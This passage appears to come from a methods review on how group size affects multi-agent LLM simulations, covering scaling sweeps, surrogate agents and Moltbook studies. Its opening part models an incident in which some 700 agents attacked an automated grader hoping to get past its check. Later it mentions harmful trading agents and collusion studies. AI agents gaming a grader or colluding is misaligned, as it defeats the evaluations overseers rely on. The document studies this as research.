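Graber models the attack as a mean-field game in which each agent decides when to attack, if at all. The agents believed that an automated grader would check how they had obtained their answers, and they hoped the attack would help them get past this check. (The grader made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.)

Let π be an agent's belief that the grader checks, ψ the hourly rate at which it expects an attack to solve its problem, and η the hourly rate at which it expects to be caught and score zero. Solving the problem helps only if the grader checks. Being caught costs the agent something only if the grader does not check, because otherwise it would have failed anyway. In the simplest version, attacking therefore pays when πψ is greater than (1−π)η, or

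π > η/(η + ψ).

Each public discovery raises ψ and so lowers the belief needed to attack. In a version that fits the record well, η is 0.001, and ψ starts at 0.0001 and doubles with each of six discoveries, so the threshold falls from 0.91 to 0.135. Agents with a belief above 0.91 attack from the start, agents below 0.135 never do, and the others join as discoveries are made. In the model, 58 percent of agents attack in total, close to the actual 57 percent. The model also reproduces the hour of the surge and the early period when about a fifth of the agents were attacking. After the surge, 92 percent of the agents on the board were attacking, but only 83 percent were in the model.

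In this version, the agents read about the same discoveries but do not otherwise influence one another. It can explain the record without feedback, even though a rush to join looks like a bank run, in which each participant gives the next a stronger reason to follow. The evidence is still limited. Graber found the fit by searching about 3,000 combinations of settings, and he inferred the spread of beliefs from the fit instead of measuring it. He notes that the agents' transcripts could be used to check that spread.

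The model takes the times of the six discoveries from the record. Graber also tried to have the population produce them at a rate proportional to the number of attackers, but this failed. He proves that such a mechanism cannot start an attack, because agents search only once some are already attacking. It also could not reproduce the timing, since each agent does better by waiting for others to make the next discovery. In the actual incident, the discoveries came from a few central agents, at least once because another agent had assigned the work. Graber concludes that a full model would need a few "major players" outside the average, whose discoveries the large population uses.

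A small experiment could probably measure how ordinary agents respond to a discovery they are given, because almost any ten of the 700 would do. Researchers could not learn from it whether or when a larger group would make the discovery.

### Harmful minorities in a simulated market

Researchers can add a known number of rare agents to a simulation instead of waiting for them to turn up. *WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a simulated financial society whose agents exchange messages over a social network and trade in a shared market for 30 days. In the main scenario, harmful agents buy an asset, promote it and sell after others have bought. A run counts as a collapse if, on any day, the harmful messages have spread widely and either the price or the ease of trading is badly disrupted. The researchers ran each condition twelve times and estimated the share of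 harmful agents at which half the runs collapse.

| Agents | Critical share of harmful agents | Critical number |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7% | 5 |
| 200 | 3.6% | 7 |
| 300 | 3.7% | 11 |
| 500 | 3.4% | 17 |
| 1,000 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 2,000 | 2.2% | 44 |

The critical share of harmful agents falls roughly as N^(−0.22), where N is the number of agents in the society, so the critical number rises roughly as N^0.78. The 95 percent interval for the size of the first exponent is 0.15 to 0.28. Doubling the society lowers the critical share by about 14 percent and raises the critical number by about 71 percent. Neither the threshold of five harmful agents nor the 5 percent share found with 100 agents therefore applies to societies of every size. A sandbox of ten agents cannot represent these conditions, because a single harmful agent is already 10 percent of the group.

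The exponent depends a good deal on the two largest societies. In both, the critical share is exactly the highest share tested, which means six of the twelve runs collapsed there. If the true collapse rate at that point is slightly below one half, the critical share lies outside the tested range and falls more slowly with size than estimated. Leaving out the society of 2,000 reduces the exponent from 0.22 to 0.18.

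In controls where Zhang and colleagues kept the number of harmful agents fixed, the damage shrank as the society grew, whether the market's capacity to absorb trades stayed constant, grew with the square root of N or grew in proportion to N. The critical share was also lower at 1,000 agents than at 100 with each of five other language models. However, language models control at most five agents in the society of 100 and ten in the society of 2,000, while rules written by the researchers control the rest. The trend was similar when such rules controlled every agent, although with six runs per condition the interval for the exponent included zero. The result is therefore mainly about rule-based traders, and a society of only language-model agents could behave differently.

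How far messages travelled affected the critical share more than how readily agents followed them. Doubling the average number of links lowered the share by 1.7 percentage points, averaged over societies of 300 and 1,000 agents, while stronger conformity barely changed it. In another scenario, colluding agents traded among themselves to fake demand (wash trading). No run of this scenario collapsed, even with 12 percent harmful agents, and the worst reached only 8 percent of the severity that counts as a collapse. Whether there is a critical share to measure can therefore depend on the type of harmful behaviour.

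### Crediting the right agents

Even when a simulation contains influential agents, they may be hard to identify. In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) replace actions with safe ones in many combinations, re-run the simulation each time, and credit each action with its average effect on an extreme event such as a market crash. They found that a small subset of agents typically drives these events. All the re-runs take a lot of computation, and published uses of this kind of credit assignment have involved about a thousand agents at most.

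*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a formula that takes less computation to test whether credit assigned in a small panel matches credit assigned in the whole population. It analyzes the public activity of 1,671,587 accounts on Bluesky, a social network, over two weeks in April 2026. The study is relevant here as a test of sampling, although these are ordinary social-media accounts rather than a controlled population of AI agents. A large share of the credit also does not prove that an account caused anything.

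For one technology topic, the researchers measured popularity with an index that combines followers, posts and replies. In the full population, the top 10 percent of accounts by followers received 24 percent of the credit. In panels of 100 accounts drawn from the most visible 5 percent, that same group received 48 percent. Choosing well-known accounts therefore made that group look about twice as important as it was.

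Random panels of 100 had a different error. The top 1 percent of accounts received 0.8 percent of the credit on average, compared with 3.7 percent in the full population. More than a third of such panels contain no account from the top 1 percent. When one is included, it can dominate the panel. For a golf tournament, the random panels gave the top group too much credit, 7.4 percent instead of 4.4 percent.

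The study's theorem guarantees that multiplying every account's credit by the same factor will correct a small panel, but only if the index is linear, meaning that each account contributes its own amount regardless of the others. The variance of the accounts' scores, for example, is not linear. Measured from a baseline of zero, an account's credit for the variance is its score times its distance from the average, divided by the number of accounts. In a panel of two accounts with scores of 2 and 4, the average is 3 and the credits are −1 and 2. If the average in the full population is 2, the first account's credit there is zero and the second's is positive, and no single factor can turn −1 into zero while keeping the second credit positive.

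With a linear index, the factor corrects the credit given to each account but doesn't correct for which accounts were chosen. Panels of highly visible accounts still overstated the share of the top 1 percent by about 20 percentage points.

### Moltbook

Researchers can look for unequal influence in a large population of agents on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 active agents over eight months. About 0.5 percent of the posts drew roughly 62 percent of the comments. About 61 percent of random samples of 100 posts would include none of these popular posts. Those samples would average about 1.8 comments per post, compared with 4.7 in the full data set.

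The site also has fewer independent decision-makers than agents. De Marzo and colleagues cite a security firm's finding that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each.

Small-group experiments had shown that language-model agents can settle on shared conventions. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 148,000 Moltbook agents and found that they converge on norms specific to each community. This matches the small-group results, except that the large population developed many local norms instead of one. But the study observed a public site and had no control group of agents that did not interact, so similar instructions from the agents' owners may explain part of the convergence.

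Studies of leadership on Moltbook disagree. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.992 for upvotes received, on a scale where 0 means equal shares and 1 means one agent has everything. The coefficient for number of posts was 0.601, so attention was much more concentrated than activity. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) also finds a small influential core. *MoltGraph* (2026) reports that a small subset of agents repeatedly anchors discussions, though the agents with the most posts often don't prompt the largest responses. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), however, finds no persistent core, because the most influential agents change from day to day.

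Part of the disagreement may come from timing. If a random 1 percent of agents led each day, one day's snapshot would show a small elite, but 26 percent of agents would have led at least once within 30 days. Such turnover would not explain why *MoltGraph* finds the same agents returning. The site also changed quickly. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 at launch, then fell to less than a tenth of that.

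How much a small sample can show depends on whether the same agents always lead. Suppose 1 percent of agents lead on any given day. If the leaders are chosen at random each day, a sample of ten agents followed for 30 days has a 95 percent chance of including a leader at some point. If the same 1 percent always lead, the chance stays at 9.6 percent however long the researchers watch.

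## How to measure dependence on size

A size sweep tests directly whether the number of agents matters by changing only that number. In practice, adding agents nearly always changes something else too, so the researcher first has to decide what to keep the same.

### What to hold fixed

Suppose four agents share a pool of 100 dollars, and a researcher wants to know what forty agents would do. If the pool stays at 100 dollars, the amount per agent falls from 25 dollars to 2.50, and the larger group may do worse only because it has less money per agent. If the pool grows to 1,000 dollars, the amount per agent stays the same, but an agent that grabs 50 dollars now takes 5 percent of the pool instead of half. The two versions test different things, and the choice should depend on what would grow along with the population in the real system. If nobody knows, the researcher can run both, as the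 WolfSociety experiments did with market capacity.

The number of links and the length of the prompt usually grow together. If every agent reads every other, an agent in a group of 4 reads 3 messages per round, and an agent in a group of 40 reads 39. Showing each agent a random sample of 3 messages at both sizes keeps the prompt the same length. The researcher can also measure the effect of a longer prompt without any group, by giving a single agent invented lists of 3 and 39 messages with the same majority. Differences in prompt length are easy to miss. Itkin gave GPT-4o a tally of its peers' opinions, which added a sentence to the prompt, and did not separately control for the extra length.

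Each agent should get at least as many turns in a large group as in a small one, and large groups often need more. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) placed agents on a square grid where each sees only the yes-or-no states of its four neighbours and then chooses its own, so the number of links per agent and the prompt length are the same at every size. He expected the settling time to grow in proportion to the number of agents, so he gave 100 agents about 200 rounds and 576 agents about 1,150. The number of model calls per run therefore grows with the square of the number of agents, from 20,000 to about 660,000.

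Some differences between sizes are not caused by interaction. If the hosted model changes after all the small groups have run, the change will look like an effect of N. Running the sizes in random order avoids this. De Nobili found that the same seeds and prompts could give slightly different outputs on different graphics processors, so he used one type throughout. Grids with odd and even widths gave different trends. In the date-writing example, an even split is possible with eight agents but not with seven. A sweep over 8, 32 and 128 agents should therefore include some runs with 9, 33 and 129.

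### Which sizes to run

Population sizes are best spaced by a constant factor, as in 5, 20, 80 and 320 agents. Random fluctuations that shrink as 1/√N halve at each step of this series, but only once over the whole series 5, 10, 15, 20.

The team-forming experiment described earlier covered too narrow a range of sizes to distinguish between two possible trends. The share of stable runs was 73.2 percent with six agents and 64.8 percent with eight. A straight line through these two values predicts 56 percent for ten agents. A power law, in which the share falls by the same percentage every time the number of agents doubles, predicts 59 percent. The measured value, 57.2 percent, is close to both. But for twenty agents the predictions are 14 and 44 percent, so a test at that size would have shown which trend fits better.

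The run at the larger size is most useful if the researcher predicts its result beforehand. To do this, the researcher fits the trend at the smaller sizes, writes down a range for the larger one, and publishes the prediction with a date. Predicting first matters because someone who has already seen all the data can nearly always find a curve that fits.

*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* contains a prediction that such a test could check. Each agent keeps a list of words, and a listener decides whether to accept the word it hears. If it does, both agents drop all their other words. The equation for average behavior with two competing words predicts that a very large population will agree only if listeners accept a word they already know in more than about a third of cases. At the highest temperature, agents built on Phi-3 did so in only about 30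 percent of cases. Very large populations of these agents should therefore stay divided, but the study's groups, which had at most 150 agents, still agreed. Runs with 1,500 and 15,000 such agents could show whether the equation is right.

### Finite-size scaling

Physicists often need to know how a huge system behaves when they can simulate only small ones. They use a method called finite-size scaling, in which they look for a rule that connects the results at different sizes and then extend it to larger ones.

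Suppose each agent starts with format A with probability q, and the whole group then adopts the majority's format. A wins in 69 percent of groups of 25 if q is 0.55, of groups of 101 if q is 0.525, and of groups of 2,501 if q is 0.505. In all three cases, (q − 0.5)√N is about 0.25, where N is the group size. If the researcher plots A's chance of winning against q, each group size has its own curve, and larger groups have steeper curves. If the researcher plots it against (q − 0.5)√N instead, the curves coincide, which is called data collapse. The researcher can use the shared curve to predict results for other sizes. With 10,001 agents and q = 0.51, A should win 98 percent of the time.

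In this example the exponent of N is known to be 1/2. Usually researchers have to find the exponents, and often a critical value, by trying values until the curves coincide. Itkin tested his tools on the Minority Game, in which agents choose one of two sides and those on the less crowded side win. Theorists know the critical point of this game, and data collapse recovered it to within 13 percent. He advises against using data collapse to find the critical group sizes in the opinion experiments, because the agents' responses in those experiments change with N.

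A fitted exponent can be badly wrong even if every measurement is perfect. Suppose the failure rate of a system with N agents is exactly 0.02 + 0.2/√N, which gives 0.12 for 4 agents and 0.07 for 16. A power law with an exponent of −0.39 passes through both points and predicts a failure rate of 0.006 for 10,000 agents. The true rate is 0.022, almost four times as high, because the power law omits the constant 0.02.

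| Agents | True failure rate | Power-law prediction | Runs needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.045 | 0.041 | 10,000 |
| 256 | 0.033 | 0.024 | 1,700 |
| 1,024 | 0.026 | 0.014 | 700 |

The last column treats the power-law prediction as exact and requires a gap of two standard errors. If each agent uses the same amount of compute at every population size, the test with 256 agents takes less compute than the one with 64, because the gap is wider and the test therefore needs far fewer runs. A researcher who can't run a wider range of sizes can at least fit a second curve with a constant added and report both predictions.

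### Three published sweeps

*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* fits a power law to the number of interactions before agreement in groups of 50 to 150 agents. For Llama agents, the exponent rises from about 1.3 at low temperature to 2.0 at the highest. A population a hundred times as large would need about 400 times as many interactions under the first exponent and 10,000 times as many under the second. The paper calls its exponents "effective" because the group sizes span only a factor of three, and it says that finding the true exponents would take groups at least ten times larger. Some Phi-3 runs reached the time limit before agreement, so that model's exponent is only a lower bound.

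De Nobili measured how fluctuations grow with grid size in simulations using three language models. For each grid size, he recorded the peak of his fluctuation measure, which is the number of agents times the variance of the majority's margin, divided by the model's temperature. If agents choose independently, the peak doesn't grow with the grid. In the Ising model, a standard model of magnets whose parts influence their neighbours, the peak grows as the grid's width to the power 1.75. De Nobili's exponents were 1.02 for a Llama model, 1.75 for Phi-4-mini and 2.01 for Mistral.

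The result for Phi-4-mini closely resembles an Ising transition, but De Nobili calls the match a coincidence. He estimated from the logs how much the neighbours' states changed an agent's answer, and for this model the effect was close to zero. Agents that ignore their neighbours cannot produce an Ising transition. The fit also covered only widths from 10 to 24.

The exponent for Mistral probably comes from the way De Nobili combined the runs. Half of the runs swap the words "yes" and "no" to cancel the model's preference for one word. In his histogram, the margin is about 1 in one half of the runs and about 0.5 in the other. Pooling the two halves adds a variance of 0.0625 at every grid size. His measure multiplies the variance by N, so this contribution grows as the width squared. For the largest grid, it alone would give a peak of 64 to 77, and the reported peak is about 80. Ordinary random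 fluctuations, which De Nobili gives as the explanation for the exponent, would leave his measure constant as the grid grows.

The study took about a billion model calls. A single run on a grid of width 240 would take 6.6 billion, so more computing is unlikely to allow a wide enough range of sizes for live agents on a grid.

A study can also have too few runs at each size to detect a trend. Wang (2026), in *A Kinetic Theory of the Gated Self-Evolving LLM Agent*, tested whether differences between repeated runs shrink as 1/√N. Here N is the number of small skill programs inside one agent, but the statistics are the same as for a population of agents. Wang ran two seeds at each of N = 5, 50 and 500 and got a fitted exponent of −0.04, while the theory predicted −0.5. Wang concludes that the test could not detect any trend.

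With two seeds, the measured spread is half the difference between two scores, which can be close to zero by luck. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the exponent has a standard error of about 0.34. In a plan written in advance, Wang had called ten seeds adequate and six marginal, but a quota reduced the number to two. A second sweep from 50 to 500, with more edits per round, gave an exponent of −0.58, which Wang counts as tentative support for the theory. The same calculation gives a standard error of about 0.68, so this result is hardly evidence for it.

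### Storing every choice in a table

Surrogate agents, or statistical copies, make it practical to simulate a wide range of population sizes. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* used them to scale from a few dozen agents to tens of thousands.

An agent in that naming game remembers up to five interactions. Each can take four forms, since the agent and its partner each used one of two words, so there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories. The researchers prompted the model to give its choice before its reason, so the choice always appears at the same place in the output. For each memory, they took the probabilities that the model assigned to the two words at that place, rescaled them to add up to 1, and stored them in a table. A simulated agent looks up its current memory in the table and draws a word with the stored probability.

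The researchers checked the table in two ways. For one model and word pair, with memories of three interactions, they had the live model answer 1,000 times for each of 64 memories. The answers differed significantly from the table for four of them, about as many as chance would produce at the 5 percent level. They also compared groups of live agents with groups of copies at several sizes, for three combinations of model and word pair, and the results agreed closely. Each live result came from 50 runs, with a margin of error as large as 14 percentage points, or from 20 runs for Llama, with a margin as large as 22. These checks would have revealed large errors in the table, but perhaps not an error of ten percentage points.

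The table should also be reliable at sizes where nobody ran live agents. The prompts never reveal the number of agents, N, so the response to a given memory cannot depend on it. If the prompts did reveal N, each size would need its own table.

The table grows quickly as the memory gets longer or the number of words increases. A memory of ten interactions has about 1.4 million possible states with two words, and a memory of five has 66,430 with three. Most tasks therefore need an equation fitted to a sample of choices instead of a full table.

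### Itkin's procedure and the coin-flip test

Itkin sets out a procedure for fitting such an equation and using it:

1. Note what the agents perceive and remember, which predicts how the copy's error will change with N.
2. Check whether agents that ignore their situation produce the same result. If they do, discard that result as a test.
3. Collect a few hundred to a few thousand decisions from the model, using the simulation's own prompts.
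4. Fit an equation with two to twelve parameters to these decisions.
5. Calculate from the equation how far the error can fall, and at what N it stops falling.
6. Simulate the copies at sizes well beyond the original.
7. Compare the outcome with the published result, which the fit never used.

The second step mattered for EconAgent, a simulated economy of households. EconAgent reported that the simulation reproduces Okun's law, the observation that output falls when unemployment rises, with a correlation of −0.918. Itkin replaced the households' decisions to work with coin flips and got −0.998. Output in this economy is almost a straight-line function of the number of people working, so the correlation appears whatever the households are like. It would also appear at any N, so a sweep would show a stable correlation that contains no information about the agents.

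EconAgent's other headline result, a negative correlation between unemployment and inflation (a Phillips curve), passed the test. It appeared only when households worked more as prices rose. However, its strength depended on the number of households. With DeepSeek agents that answered a short prompt, the correlation went from −0.34 with 20 households to −0.61 with 500. The published value is −0.619, so whether a replication reproduces it depends partly on its size.

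The prompt mattered at least as much. With 100 households, the correlation was −0.43 when DeepSeek answered directly and −0.73 when it reasoned first. Rewording the inflation figure in stronger terms changed the direct-answer correlation to +0.04 but hardly affected the other. Results from a copy of the simulation therefore apply to one model with one prompt. With the reasoning prompt, other models gave correlations as far from the published value as −0.84.

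Itkin paid 44 cents for 3,000 decisions, while a single run with a thousand live agents can cost tens of dollars and take tens of hours. One or two thousand decisions were enough when the equation had four input variables, but with fewer variables the error stayed too large however many decisions he collected.

### Where copies fail

Memory is manageable if it is short. Itkin measured how DeepSeek agents changed an attitude after a series of conversations. Together, earlier conversations had 47 percent as much weight as the current one, and almost all of that came from the last few. A copy of such an agent therefore needs only a short record of the past. A short record isn't enough for an agent that keeps notes for weeks and searches them when needed.

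A good copy of the agents can still give the wrong result if the environment is wrong. TwinMarket is a simulated stock market whose AI investors produce realistic returns, including more extreme moves than a normal distribution predicts. Itkin's copies of these investors followed trends and imitated others, as the originals did, but their returns were close to normally distributed in a simple market where trades moved prices moderately. The extreme moves appeared when he made prices react more strongly to trades. He could not have learned how strongly prices should react by questioning the agents.

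Agents that use open-ended language and tools are harder to copy, because a copy can only choose among the options the researcher listed. It can't write a persuasive argument nobody has thought of or make the kind of discovery that the attack on Hugging Face relied on. Agents that learn are also hard to copy, because the copy keeps the habits they had when it was fitted.

Agents may also behave differently because the population is large. For example, they might stop trusting strangers or appoint a coordinator. Researchers can measure part of this effect by asking the model about situations that would occur only in a large group, such as a list of a thousand conflicting messages. Each answer takes one long prompt, without simulating a large group. But researchers have to guess what those situations would be, so at least one live run at a larger size is still valuable. Itkin's comparisons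 don't include the most demanding test, which would be to run the original simulation's own model and try to reproduce the published number.

### One answer for many agents

AgentTorch, a framework for simulations with millions of agents, uses a simpler kind of copy. Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used it in *On The Limits of Agency in Agent-based Models* to simulate the 8.4 million residents of New York City during the COVID-19 pandemic. They sorted residents into types by characteristics such as age and income, and asked GPT-3.5 three times per type whether such a person would go to work. They turned the answers into a probability for each type, then used it to decide at random whether each resident of that type went to work. Each weekly decision for the whole city took about 400 queries.

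With a limit of 300 queries per step, Chopra and colleagues compared a method based on types of resident with simple rules for all 8.4 million residents and with 300 live agents whose results they scaled up to the city. The mean squared error in forecasting unemployment was 25 for the types, 41 for the rules and 57 for the live agents. The methods ranked in the same order for infections. The researchers conclude that simulating the full population is crucial.

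The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size, since it changed both the kind and the number of agents. Running the types and the rules with 300 residents as well would have shown how much of the difference comes from size.

The method also has an error that is the same for a thousand residents as for a hundred thousand, because it comes from using only three answers per type. If people of some type would go to work half of the time, all three answers will agree in one case out of four, and everyone of that type will then go to work or everyone will stay at home. In the researchers' own tests, asking GPT-3.5 more often per type improved the match with employment data considerably.

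### Simulators with very many live agents

A few systems run very large numbers of language-model agents. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates X and Reddit with up to a million agents. AgentSociety, a simulated city, has more than 10,000, and other researchers have proposed frameworks for a billion. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such simulations as a trade-off between computing power, run time, number of agents and the accuracy of each agent's behaviour.

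OASIS saves computation by keeping only some agents active at a time and by not calling the model for every action. If 1 percent of a million agents are active in a given step, only 10,000 can react to one another in that step, so a report should give both the total number of agents and the number active per step. The agents choose from 23 actions, such as posting and following, and all act at the same moment. According to *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025), they do little long-term reflection or learning from feedback, and the default version gives them no way to coordinate in groups. To study collusion, that paper had to add private channels and a shared group memory. If a million agents in the default version never colluded, that would not show whether agents that can send private messages would collude.

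Yang and colleagues did vary the number of agents. They report that larger groups showed stronger group dynamics and more diverse and helpful opinions. This is a real comparison of sizes, but other things may have changed along with size. Suppose every agent sees the ten most popular posts. With 100 posts, these are the top 10 percent, and with a million they are the top 0.001 percent. Opinions in the feed could therefore look more helpful in a larger population even if the average post were no better. A second sweep that keeps the number of competing posts fixed would separate this selection effect from the effect of having more agents.

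Few studies so far compare populations of different sizes. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* reports that the vast majority compare a single agent with a population of one fixed size.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Cost | Claim it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size sweep with live agents | Calls grow at least in proportion to N, for every run | How the outcome changes within the tested range | The trend may change beyond that range |
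| Finite-size scaling | Little beyond the sweep itself | A prediction for a larger N, which one larger run can test | A short range can fit several laws |
| Surrogate agents | Hundreds or thousands of calls, then almost nothing | How often each outcome occurs at large N, including rare ones | The copy may lack a behaviour that matters |
| One very large live simulation | Often millions of calls | The outcome can happen at that size, in that simulator | It gives no frequency and no trend |

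Suppose a researcher can make three million calls, and each agent acts once per round for 100 rounds, using one call each time. A hundred runs at each of three sizes (10, 40 and 160 agents) take 2.1 million calls. Another 10,000 calls are more than enough to fit a copy. The researcher checks the copy against these runs, then uses it to simulate groups of 640 agents a few thousand times, which gives a predicted distribution of outcomes at that size. Ten live runs with 640 agents take 640,000 calls and can show whether the prediction is roughly right. The remaining 250,000 calls can be used for control runs without interaction. A single run with a million agents would use all three million calls in three rounds.
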